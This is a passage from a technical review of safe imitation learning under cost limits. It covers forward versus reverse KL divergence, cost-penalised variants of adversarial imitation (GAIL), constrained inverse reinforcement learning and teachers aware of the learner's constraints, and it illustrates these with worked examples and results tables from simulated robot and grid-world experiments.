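Close imitation is therefore a poor substitute for a cost limit. All these bounds compare the learner with the true expert, but the learner can only measure its distance from an estimate of the expert. The bounds also don't ensure that the learner meets the limit if the expert exceeds it. Checking the limit directly is easier because it requires only the learner's average cost, which a designer can estimate from the learner's runs without knowing λ_e.

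### An obstacle with two ways around it

Now suppose λ_e is known but the learner's policy cannot reproduce it. Take the expert from the last section who steers left or right around a tree with equal probability, and suppose the steering angles are normally distributed around −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Any angle between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the tree. The learner's policy is a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the learner can adjust only its mean m.

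| Distance from the expert | Straight ahead (m = 0) | One side (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| Reverse KL | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| Squared Euclidean, with an integral for the sum | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Under forward KL, the best m is the average of the expert's steering angles, which is zero, so the learner drives into the tree. This is called mode averaging or mode-covering. Under reverse KL, a learner that always goes right has a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.7, from leaving out the left turns. Squared Euclidean distance also leads the learner to choose a side, since a policy aimed at the tree hardly overlaps with the expert's behaviour.

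A cost limit prevents the worst outcome but does not make the three distances equivalent. Suppose the designer allows a collision in 5% of runs. Under reverse KL or squared Euclidean distance, the learner goes to one side with m = 1 and collides in 0.6% of runs, so the limit has no effect. Under forward KL, the learner moves only as far from the centre as the limit requires, to m = 0.83, and collides in exactly 5% of runs.

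Simple policies also undermine the method for finding the solution. Ying and colleagues assume that the policies can represent every behaviour, which keeps the set of possible occupancy measures convex, but here the set isn't convex. Under forward KL, the best m stays at 0 until the penalty for a collision reaches about 6.4, then jumps to about 0.51. The collision probability drops from 99% to 48%, so no penalty produces a policy that exactly meets a limit of, say, 70%.

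Randomisation solves both problems in this example. If the agent flips a coin at the start of each run to choose between the left-hand and right-hand policies, it copies the expert exactly.

### The experiments of 2019

Ke and colleagues tested this idea on tasks small enough to compare every available policy exactly. In one task, the expert chose between actions a and b with equal probability and never took a third action, c. The learner had three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that took a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected the mixture, even when ε was small and the mixture nearly always took c. Reverse KL selected a policy that always took the same action, unless ε was high enough that the mixture nearly matched the expert.

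The second task was a 3-by-3 grid with an undesirable cell in the centre and demonstrations on both sides of it. Reverse KL again selected one of the expert's routes, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected a policy in between. Ke and colleagues computed the divergences exactly, so estimation errors cannot explain these choices. When they instead estimated the divergences from samples, the estimates for these two were often far too low for the policies that looked best.

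Ke and colleagues' tests on simulated robots are weaker evidence. Reverse KL reached higher rewards than Jensen–Shannon on three of six robots and similar rewards on the others. But both methods kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in the true reward, which an apprentice would not normally have, with a weight of 20%. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning that had only one way of doing the task, so the tests could not show how either method chooses between modes.

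*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compared the two directions of KL divergence on four simulated robots. It considered two possible explanations for why newer imitation methods did so much better than behavioural cloning with few demonstrations. The first was that the newer methods match the states the expert visits as well as the actions. The second was that they are mode-seeking, whereas behavioural cloning minimises a forward KL.

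To separate the two explanations, they built a method that minimises forward KL between full occupancy measures. They compared it with behavioural cloning and an existing method that minimises reverse KL. Both occupancy methods estimate the divergence adversarially, as the next section explains. Each learner trained on every twentieth step of 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations. The table gives the average return over three training runs with four demonstrations, when the learner always took its most likely action.

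| Robot | Behavioural cloning | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Forward KL did about as well as reverse KL, so the direction of the KL divergence cannot explain most of the gap. Ghasemipour and colleagues credit the improvement to matching the expert's states. When the learners drew their actions at random from their policies instead, forward KL had the higher average return in all 12 combinations of robot and number of demonstrations. That isn't strong evidence for forward KL, since they report that either method can perform better with enough tuning.

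The direction of KL divergence matters when the learner cannot represent all the ways an expert does a task. It mattered much less in the robot experiments, where the experts had only one way of doing each task. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the robot experiments did not test whether direction matters more when experts do the same task in several ways.

Neither paper imposed a cost limit. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) followed up on both with demonstrations that showed the expert's observations but not its actions. They found that minimising these divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability, so they changed how the learner represents the divergence.

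### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work on language models again compares the two directions of KL divergence, and the better one depends on the task. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small model learned mathematical reasoning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful. Unlike an expert, the reference model is a starting point that the learner is supposed to improve on.

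*Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) is closer to imitation. A student model learns from a teacher that has extra information about each question. Reverse KL produced very large gradients early in training, and the reward soon collapsed. Forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less, partly because it pushed the student to copy behaviour that made sense only with the teacher's extra information. The method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

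The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) recommends reverse KL for a learner that should copy some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. An apprentice whose expert breaks the cost limit is such a learner, provided the demonstrations include enough safe behaviour to copy. The review notes that reverse KL requires new samples from the learner, whereas forward KL needs only the demonstrations. This extra sampling matters less under a cost limit, because the designer must run the learner anyway to estimate its expected cost.

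## Adversarial imitation with a cost penalty in simulated robots

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used in many of these experiments, has 17 numbers for its state and 6 for its action. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ state-action pairs. No learner can store an occupancy measure of that size, so it has to work from samples of the expert's demonstrations and its own runs.

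Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, trains a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and trains the learner to make them indistinguishable.

### How a classifier measures the gap

For each pair, the classifier outputs q(s,a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. Training adjusts the classifier to make this score as large as possible:

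Σ λ(s,a) log q(s,a) + Σ λ_e(s,a) log(1 − q(s,a))

The best output q for each pair is λ/(λ + λ_e). For example, if the learner spends 3% of its time on a pair and the expert spends 1%, the best q is 0.75.

The best possible score depends on how much the two behaviours differ. Let m be their average, (λ + λ_e)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(λ, λ_e) = ½ D(λ ‖ m) + ½ D(λ_e ‖ m)

and the best score is 2 JS − 2 log 2. If the learner matches the expert, the classifier can only guess, and the divergence is zero. If the two have no pairs in common, the classifier is always right, and the divergence is log 2, its maximum. Ho and Ermon leave out the two halves, which doubles the value.

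The learner's reward is −log q(s,a), which is high where its behaviour looks like the expert's. The derivative of 2 JS with respect to λ(s,a) is log q + log 2, so this reward is also the pseudo-reward for 2 JS, up to a constant that makes no difference. For the robot in the hall, when the expert leaves with probability 1/2 and the learner with probability 1/11, the reward is 0.17 for waiting and 1.04 for going or being at the dock, so it favours leaving sooner, as the other pseudo-rewards do.

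Each round of GAIL has three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Change the classifier by one gradient step that increases its score.
3. Change the policy by one step that increases the reward −log q.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This keeps each update small, as in the primal-dual loop.

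The learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence only approximately, because the classifier is a neural network that takes one step per round and never quite reaches its best output. This is partly an advantage. Ho and Ermon point out that matching a small sample exactly would stop the learner from visiting any pair missing from the recordings, whereas a network usually gives similar outputs for similar pairs.

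With four demonstrations of HalfCheetah, GAIL reached a return of 4,516, about the same as the expert's 4,463. Matching feature expectations reached 734 and behavioural cloning −494. On Ant, a four-legged robot, feature matching did worse than random actions. GAIL needed little expert data, but most of the robots had to train for 25 million steps. A cost limit that holds only at the end of training does not restrict what the robot does during those steps.

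### Which distances a classifier can supply

For the best classifier, (1−q)/q equals the ratio λ_e/λ, so other functions of q give the pseudo-rewards for other distances, again up to a constant.

| Distance | Pseudo-reward from the best classifier | In terms of occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon (doubled) | −log q | log(1 + λ_e/λ) |
| Reverse KL | log((1−q)/q) | log(λ_e/λ) |
| Forward KL | (1−q)/q | λ_e/λ |

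The two occupancy-matching methods that Ghasemipour and colleagues compared also learn from a classifier. Ho and Ermon show that changing the classifier's training loss gives a family of divergences that depend on this ratio. Squared Euclidean distance is not in the family because its pseudo-reward, 2(λ_e − λ), depends on a difference. The classifier cannot distinguish a state-action pair with shares of 2% and 1% from one with shares of 0.0002% and 0.0001%, since the ratio is the same in both cases.

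With the Jensen–Shannon divergence and a limit of 0.4, the solution for the earlier example of the driver who takes all three routes is (0.254, 0.292, 0.454), between the solutions for the two KL divergences. For the driver who never takes the free route, it is (0.245, 0.311, 0.445), whereas reverse KL has no finite solution. On the path with the forbidden state, the learner takes the detour in about 17% of its runs, compared with none under reverse KL and 74% under squared Euclidean distance. The reward for something the expert never does is zero, the lowest value −log q can take, which discourages new behaviour without ruling it out.

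### Adding the price of cost

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, add a cost limit to GAIL. Their algorithm, Lagrangian GAIL (LGAIL), gives the learner the reward

−log q(s,a) − μ c(s,a)

and adjusts the multiplier μ during training, as in the primal-dual loop. The designer chooses the limit, so one set of demonstrations can serve for several limits, including ones the expert does not meet.

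A designer could instead fix μ in advance, but the right value depends on the distance as well as the task. In the robot example with a limit of 1.5, μ should be 0.143 for squared Euclidean distance and about 0.33 for GAIL's reward, even though the best policy is the same for both. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models on a known task reward, makes a related objection to fixed penalties, which is that a run that exceeds the cost budget can still score well if its reward is high enough.

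Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, instead add a layer to the policy that maps every action into a set of safe actions. This gives a worst-case guarantee, which a penalty on average cost cannot, but the designer must be able to specify which actions are safe in each state.

### Costs without a stated limit

Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can measure costs but does not know the expert's limit. For example, an electric vehicle might have sensors for battery level and temperature, but the learner has not been told which readings are acceptable. Shao et al. use the average cost of the expert's recorded episodes as the limit.

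A perfect imitator would meet this limit automatically, so the limit matters only because imitation is imperfect. It makes the learner avoid errors that add to the cost.

Shao and colleagues propose three methods, all of which take their imitation reward from a GAIL classifier.

**CCIL** (Cost-ConstraIned Lagrangian) adds a multiplier, μ, to GAIL. The learner separately estimates how much each action improves imitation and how much it adds to future cost, then subtracts μ times the second estimate from the first. The objective is the same as LGAIL's except for the choice of limit.

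**MALM** (Meta-Gradients for Lagrangian Multipliers) adjusts the multiplier twice per round. It uses 70% of each batch for the CCIL updates and the other 30% to reduce the average of

(A(s,a) − μ c(s,a))²

where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is for imitation than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Costs here are 0 or 1, so only the costly steps affect the choice of μ, and the best value is their average advantage. If costly steps have an average advantage of 0.3, the second update moves μ towards 0.3, at which point they are no longer attractive on average. But this update takes no account of the limit. Where the two updates balance, the learner's cost can be above or below the expert's.

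**CVAG** (Cost-Violation-based Alternating Gradient) has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost is at or below the expert's, the next policy step improves imitation and ignores cost. Otherwise, the next step reduces cost and ignores imitation. With an expert cost of 51.1, a learner at 52 therefore gets the same kind of correction as one at 500. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) also alternates imitation with safety steps, and reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% in simulated racing.

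### Twelve tasks

Half of the tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. A point robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo has to reach a goal or press a button. *Safe CoR* (2024) describes a goal task with eight hazard areas and a button task with four buttons, five hazard areas and four moving obstacles. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1.

The other six tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its robots have no built-in costs, so Shao and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to each step on which a quantity exceeded a threshold. That quantity was the size of the action for HalfCheetah and Hopper, included both action size and contact forces for Ant and Humanoid, and was speed for Swimmer and Walker2d.

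The experts were policies trained by constrained reinforcement learning, and each supplied ten recorded episodes. They were not especially safe. The point robot's expert averaged a cost of 51.1 on the goal task, PointGoal1. By comparison, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), whose learners train on a known reward, uses a cost limit of 25 for nearly all its baselines, including those on a task also called PointGoal1.

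In the table, the first number for each method is the percentage of the expert's reward it recovered. The second is how much its episode cost exceeded the expert's average, or zero if it did not. The figures are averages over the last 100 rounds, and Shao and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds.

| Task | Expert's cost | GAIL | LGAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
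| PointGoal1 | 51.1 | 95 / 7.3 | 95 / 9.0 | 94 / 9.6 | 95 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| CarGoal1 | 45.2 | 74 / 20.6 | 72 / 7.3 | 76 / 1.5 | 67 / 0 | 61 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 196.6 | 61 / 18.0 | 59 / 13.3 | 58 / 1.3 | 52 / 13.3 | 42 / 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 57.9 | 45 / 15.0 | 25 / 0 | 36 / 0 | 29 / 0 | 33 / 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 95 / 392.1 | 52 / 1.1 | 44 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 53 / 0 |
| Walker2d | 130.1 | 99 / 10.2 | 99 / 7.0 | 99 / 1.3 | 99 / 2.3 | 97 / 0 |
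| Humanoid | 206.6 | 123 / 73.5 | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 96 / 2.9 | 82 / 0 |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on all 12 tasks. The clearest case is HalfCheetah, where the expert used excessively large actions on about 55% of the 1,000 steps in an episode and GAIL did so on about 94%. GAIL still recovered 95% of the expert's reward on this task, so a learner can look like a good imitator when judged by reward even if its cost is far from the expert's.

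The methods with a cost term greatly reduced the excess, but usually also reduced reward. CVAG had no violations on seven tasks, MALM on six, CCIL on five and LGAIL on four. Averaged over all 12 tasks, GAIL recovered 83% of the expert's reward, MALM 75%, CCIL 73%, LGAIL 70% and CVAG 65%.

Shao and colleagues conclude that MALM gives the best balance, but its advantage over CCIL in average reward comes entirely from HalfCheetah. Without that task, CCIL would be slightly ahead, at 76% to 75%. MALM has the smaller total violation, but on CarButton1 it exceeded the expert's cost by ten times as much as CCIL did.

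They also rank the methods by a penalised return, which subtracts 1.2 times the relative excess cost from the share of reward recovered. The reported values do not match that formula. For GAIL on HalfCheetah, the formula gives about 0.09, but the reported value is −5.91. It is safer to compare the methods on the separate reward and cost figures.

The other two baselines had no cost term. Behavioural cloning exceeded the expert's cost by 393 on HalfCheetah and 214 on Ant. IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations without a classifier, never recovered more than 36% of the expert's reward. It had no violations on nine tasks, but a robot can easily keep its cost low if it hardly performs the task.

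### Was the comparison with LGAIL fair?

LGAIL requires a cost limit, which this setting does not provide. Cheng and colleagues had set theirs below the lowest cost of any expert episode, so Shao and colleagues gave LGAIL a limit of 90% of that lowest cost. They then scored every method against the expert's average cost, the limit their own methods had trained on.

The difference can be large. On CarButton1, the expert's cost averaged 196.6, with a standard deviation of 25.4. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, the lowest of ten episodes would be about 157, and LGAIL's limit would be about 142. LGAIL would have had to reduce its cost to 28% below the standard used to judge it. This puts it at a disadvantage on reward but should give it an advantage on cost violations, because it has a wide margin for error.

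That advantage did not appear consistently. LGAIL had a larger violation than CCIL on six tasks and a smaller one on three. On Hopper, the expert's average cost was 433.6, so LGAIL's limit was at most 390. Its violation measured from 433.6 was still 7.9, so at least some of its runs must have ended far above their own limit.

A stricter limit cannot explain this. Training noise or poor tuning is more likely, since each round used 2,000 steps, or about two full episodes, which is too few to estimate average cost well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) tries to reduce the resulting oscillations by treating training as a feedback loop that controls cost and corrects for estimated disturbances. Its experiments use ordinary safe reinforcement learning, where the reward is known.

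Tuning can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, raising one learning rate of a standard Lagrangian method from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced its return on PointGoal1 to about zero. A network that estimated future cost in the same work drifted to about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100. Setting a floor at zero fixed this. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to study over 50 such settings on ten tasks, without any cost limit. When results are close, five runs per method are too few to separate the effect of an algorithm from that of its settings.

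A fair test would give LGAIL and CCIL the same limit, the expert's average cost. With that limit the two methods have the same objective, so the test would mostly compare their implementations. It would also leave out LGAIL's main purpose, which is to meet limits that differ from the expert's average cost.

### Why the results do not rank the distances

The experiments are good evidence that a cost term helps an imperfect imitator. They don't test whether the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a good choice under a cost limit, because GAIL, LGAIL and all three new methods use it. Behavioural cloning minimises a forward KL divergence, but it also has no cost term and doesn't interact with the simulator during training, so its results do not isolate the effect of the distance.

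Changing the divergence in these experiments would not have been a strong test either. The expert meets the limit, so the ideal solution would be the same for every distance, as it was in the three-route problem with a loose limit. Any difference would come from estimation errors or from policies too simple to copy the expert.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019) come closer to comparing distances in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They extended GAIL, aiming to keep the learner's average loss in its worst runs no higher than the expert's. They built one version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and another with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one behaviour into the other. Unlike the other distances, the Wasserstein distance treats a state-action pair close to the expert's as better than one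 far away.

On a noisy version of cart-pole, Lacotte and colleagues measured the average loss plus half the average loss over the worst 30% of runs, so lower scores are better. The Jensen–Shannon version scored −425, the Wasserstein version −312 and the expert −479. They decline to compare the two versions directly because the versions solve different problems, and they suspect that too small a network hurt the Wasserstein version. The networks differed in size, and only the Jensen–Shannon version began with 100 rounds of ordinary GAIL.

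Their experiments also fixed the weight on risk in advance instead of adjusting a multiplier until the learner met a limit. The learner did not observe the true costs, so the risk term used a cost function learned by the classifier. The gap between −425 and −312 could therefore come from the distance, the networks or the training procedure, and it does not show how either distance would perform under a limit on observed cost.

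## When the learner's limit is stricter than the expert's

Shao and colleagues took the limit from the expert's own average cost. If a designer sets a stricter limit, the expert's behaviour violates it, so the learner must behave differently from the expert.

A learner with a stricter limit than the expert's can choose the permitted behaviour nearest to the expert's. Alternatively, it can infer a reward that explains what the expert did, then find the policy that earns the most reward within its own limit. On the path with the forbidden state, a learner that infers the expert wanted to reach s10 always takes the detour, while one that chooses the nearest behaviour by reverse KL stops and waits.

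### How far apart the two answers can be

In an example from *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), an agent collects objects on a grid, and each object reappears as soon as the agent takes it. A star is worth 1 and a plus is worth 0.9, so the expert goes to the nearest star and stays there. There are green markers near the stars, and the learner may be within one cell of a marker at most 10% of the time.

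We can simplify this by ignoring walking time. Let x and y be the shares of time spent at a star and at a plus. The expert's point is (1, 0), and the learner's x can be at most 0.1. The squared distance between them is at least 0.81 + y², so the nearest permitted behaviour has y = 0. The learner spends 10% of its time at a star, stays away from the plus objects for the other 90%, and earns 0.1 per step. A learner given the rewards would spend that 90% at a plus and earn 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 per step.

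Staying away from the plus objects is less foolish than it looks, because the demonstrations show only that a plus is worth less than a star. The expert would have behaved in exactly the same way if a plus were worth −0.9, and the policy that earns 0.91 would then earn −0.71.

A good argument for choosing the nearest permitted policy is therefore that it requires no theory of the expert's goals. As the first section showed, the Euclidean distance between two vectors of feature expectations is the largest possible difference in return over all weight vectors of length at most 1. The nearest permitted policy therefore also has the smallest worst-case shortfall against the expert over those weights.

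Inferring the goal is better when the designer knows something that the demonstrations don't show, such as which features the reward can depend on. A learner that knows the driver wants to get to the airport can plan a route around a closed bridge, even if the driver has always crossed that bridge.

### Constrained inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to experts who act under expected-cost limits. They assume that the expert chooses the occupancy measure λ that maximises

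Σ r(s,a) λ(s,a) − f(λ), over λ in Λ with Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a) ≤ b

Here r is the unknown reward, c is a known cost, b is the limit on average cost per step and f is a convex regulariser. Without f, a reward of zero would explain any expert, since every policy would be optimal. If f is strictly convex, each reward has exactly one optimal occupancy measure, so optimising a reward that explains the expert reproduces the expert's behaviour.

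The usual choice for f is the negative entropy of the action probabilities. An expert with this regulariser prefers better actions but sometimes takes every action. We can therefore infer how much worse the second-best action is than the best from how often the expert takes it.

To find the reward, the designer solves

min over r of max over λ of Σ r(s,a) (λ(s,a) − λ_e(s,a)) − f(λ)

where λ has to respect the limit. The inner problem looks for the behaviour that most outperforms the expert under r, and the outer problem looks for the reward that leaves the smallest advantage. If the expert is optimal for some reward in the class under consideration, the solutions are exactly the rewards for which it is optimal.

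This only works with a limit that the expert respects. Under the learner's stricter limit, no reward makes the expert optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that exchanging the min and the max turns the problem into minimising a distance from λ_e, plus f(λ), within the limit. For rewards that are linear in the features, with weights of length at most 1, the distance is the Euclidean one between feature expectations. A designer who uses the stricter limit for inference is therefore again looking for the nearest permitted behaviour. To infer the expert's goal, the designer has to use the expert's own limit and impose the learner's limit only when planning.

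### Which rewards explain the same behaviour

Even with a strictly convex regulariser, many rewards fit the same expert. Choose any number η(s) for each state and add this to the reward:

η(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) η(s′)

The Bellman flow constraints imply that this changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, (1−γ) Σ ρ(s) η(s), so it can't be detected from behaviour. Such a change is called potential shaping. For the robot in the hall, let η be 10 at the dock and 0 in the hall. The reward for going to the dock then falls by 9, and the reward for each step at the dock rises by 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of these later increases is exactly 9, so going to the dock is as attractive as before.

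An active limit, one the expert uses up exactly, adds to the ambiguity. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, an expert chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, with entropy as the regulariser. Without a limit it would take the better action 88% of the time, but the limit holds it to 75%. An expert with no limit would also choose that action 75% of the time if it were worth only 1.1 more than the other. With the limit in place, any difference of 1.1 or more therefore fits the behaviour. In general, the designer can add any positive multiple of the cost to a fitting reward, because the limit stops the expert from incurring more cost in response.

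Actions that the expert never takes also leave the reward ambiguous, because their reward could be lower by any amount without changing what the expert does. An entropy regulariser rules this out by making the expert take every action, but a squared Euclidean regulariser does not. With the regulariser ½‖λ‖² and no limit, the same expert always takes the better action, and any reward difference of 1 or more between the actions fits this behaviour.

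### Carrying a reward over to a new limit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for regularisers like entropy, the inferred rewards are guaranteed to work for all small changes in the dynamics and all limits only if they equal the true reward up to a constant. Potential shaping is harmful here because it depends on the old transition probabilities. If the robot's door starts to stick half the time, the robot still loses the extra 9 each time it tries to leave but gains only 4.5 on average, so the added reward now keeps it in the hall.

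This condition always fails if the designer allows every possible reward and there is more than one state. It can hold if the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank test, which passes when no combination of the features equals a shaping term plus a combination of the costs. If the test passes, the reward is fully determined. Running the test requires knowing the transition probabilities and the costs.

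Tightening a limit requires much weaker conditions than this theorem does. Suppose the dynamics stay the same, the regulariser is entropy and there is only one limit, which the expert uses up. The fitting rewards then differ only by shaping terms and multiples of the cost. If the designer lowers the limit, the learner uses up the new allowance under every one of these rewards. All the policies that do so have the same expected cost, so adding a multiple of the cost to the reward doesn't change which is best. In the two-action example, lowering the limit from 75% to 50% gives 50% for every fitting reward, while removing the limit could give anything from 75% upwards. With two active limits the argument can fail, because tightening one may leave slack in the other under some fitting rewards but not others.

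The same conditions also remove most of the difference between inferring a goal and choosing the nearest behaviour. The gradient of f at λ_e is always one of the fitting rewards. Planning for it within the new limit means minimising

f(λ) − f(λ_e) − Σ ∂f/∂λ(s,a) · (λ(s,a) − λ_e(s,a))

with the derivatives taken at λ_e. This is a measure of distance from the expert, called a Bregman divergence. It is squared Euclidean distance if f is ‖λ‖², and for a single choice with entropy it is reverse KL. Take the driver who uses the three routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The inferred rewards are the logarithms of these shares, and planning under the limit of 0.4 gives (0.216, 0.367, 0.416), the reverse KL solution from the worked example.

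The answers differ if the designer treats the expert's variation as error. The learner then plans for the same rewards without the regulariser, and takes the middle route 80% of the time and the free route 20%. The answers can also differ when there are few demonstrations, because weights learned from the demonstrated states also apply to states missing from the demonstrations.

### The grid-world test

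Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on a grid of 36 cells with two rewarding cells and two restricted areas. The expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each restricted area. They inferred rewards from the expert's exact occupancy measure, with and without taking the limits into account. They used two sets of features: one covered only the 20 boundary cells and passed the rank test, while the other covered all 36 cells and failed it.

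The table gives the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's occupancy measure and that of an expert under the same limits. The largest possible value is 2.

| Inference | Features | Same limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With limits | 20 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| With limits | 36 | below 0.00001 | 0.021 |
| Without limits | 20 | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Without limits | 36 | 0.009 | 0.28 |

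Ignoring the limits during inference caused the largest error, because the reward then had to account for the expert's caution as well as its goals. The error was 0.28, which means the learner spent 14% of its discounted time differently from the expert. Failing the rank test changed only about 1% of that time.

The experiment removed the limits but did not tighten them, so it did not test the case where the argument above predicts less trouble. It also used perfect information about the expert. With sampled demonstrations, the policy error of constrained inference fell towards zero as the number of runs rose from 10 to 10,000, while inference without limits left a large error. The theoretical guarantee requires more data than that, about 23,000 runs of 42 steps each for 36 features between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

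### An algorithm with a convergence guarantee

*Provable Convergence Guarantees for Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Renard, 2023), a master's thesis supervised by Kamgarpour, analyses an algorithm for this problem called NPG-CIRL. The algorithm extends the primal-dual loop by learning the reward as well as the Lagrange multiplier on the cost. Each round also raises the reward weights of features that the expert accumulates more of than the learner, and lowers the others. The policy receives an entropy bonus as well.

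The algorithm updates the policy with a natural policy gradient step, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. With exact gradients, it needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of a solution and satisfy the limits. With sampled runs, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, as does Ying and colleagues' imitation method. The analysis of the sampled version assumes that the learner knows the rescaling matrix exactly.

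Renard's motivating example is a car that learns from drivers on Swiss roads and then drives faster on a German autobahn without new demonstrations. Loosening the limit in this way is harder than tightening it, because a driver who always travels at the Swiss limit shows that he would like to go at least that fast, but not how fast he would go without the limit. The algorithm's convergence does not resolve this ambiguity, so the reward features have to rule it out.

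### A teacher who knows the learner's limit

If the expert can choose what to demonstrate, the learner may not need to infer anything. Tschiatschek and colleagues study a teacher who knows the true reward and the learner's constraints. The teacher demonstrates the policy with the highest reward among those the learner is permitted to follow. The learner can match this policy exactly, so it earns the highest return its constraints allow, even if it only looks for the nearest permitted behaviour.

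Tschiatschek and colleagues measure the benefit as the reward of the best permitted policy minus the reward of the permitted policy nearest to the unconstrained expert. This difference is never negative, and in the simplified star example it is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81. With linear constraints, the teacher can find the best permitted policy by linear programming.

The experiments used 10-by-10 grids with two stars, two plus objects and two dots worth 0.2 each. Green markers were placed near the stars and yellow ones near the plus objects. Five learners avoided increasingly large areas around the markers. Their constraints were soft, and the penalty for violating them had twice the weight of the penalty for failing to match the teacher. The aware teacher could no longer use a linear program and instead solved a non-convex problem by gradient steps from two starting points. The table shows each learner's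 average reward over ten random grids.

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores constraints | Teacher accounts for them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green markers up to 1 cell away | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also green at 2 cells, and cells with yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also yellow at 1 cell | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also yellow at 2 cells | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner's 7.20 is 90% of 8.00, as we would expect if it collected plus objects instead of stars. It learned almost nothing from demonstrations of star collecting, although the plus objects were still available to it.

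A teacher may not know the learner's constraints at first. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore let the teacher observe the learner's feature expectations after each round and adapt. In one version, the teacher keeps an estimate of what the learner is permitted to do and narrows it whenever the learner fails to match a demonstration. Once the learner matches a demonstration to within ε, its reward is within about ε of the best it could earn. In the other version, the teacher demonstrates behaviour slightly better than the learner's last attempt, choosing it by moving from the learner's feature expectations in the direction of the true reward weights.

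Tschiatschek and colleagues tested both versions of the adaptive teacher on the learner that avoided only the green markers, now with a hard limit that allowed it some time near them. On the 10-by-10 grid, the learner earned a reward of 7.62 with a teacher who knew the limit, compared with 3.94 with one who ignored the limit. Both adaptive teachers came close to the informed teacher's result, though the first version's result got slightly worse after three rounds because the learner only approximated its nearest behaviour.

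These results assume that the teacher knows the reward weights as numbers, which a human expert usually doesn't. A human expert may still achieve much the same thing by performing the task again within the learner's limit, as a driving instructor does with a nervous pupil.

### Experts who make mistakes

An expert that exceeds the learner's limit may still be very good at pursuing its own goals. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, consider experts who are bad at pursuing theirs. They describe the goal as a cost to minimise, which plays the role of a negative reward and has nothing to do with a safety limit. The designer supplies a rough guess at this cost. The method then looks for a cost that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

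α · (squared distance from the guess) + (expert's expected cost − lowest achievable expected cost)

The second term is small if the expert looks nearly optimal. With α = 0, a cost of zero everywhere is always a solution. The regulariser, the term multiplied by α, resolves this ambiguity by pulling the inferred cost towards the guess. It applies to the goal, whereas the regulariser in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method applies to behaviour. In the star example, a guess that a plus is worth about 0.9 would supply the information missing from the demonstrations.

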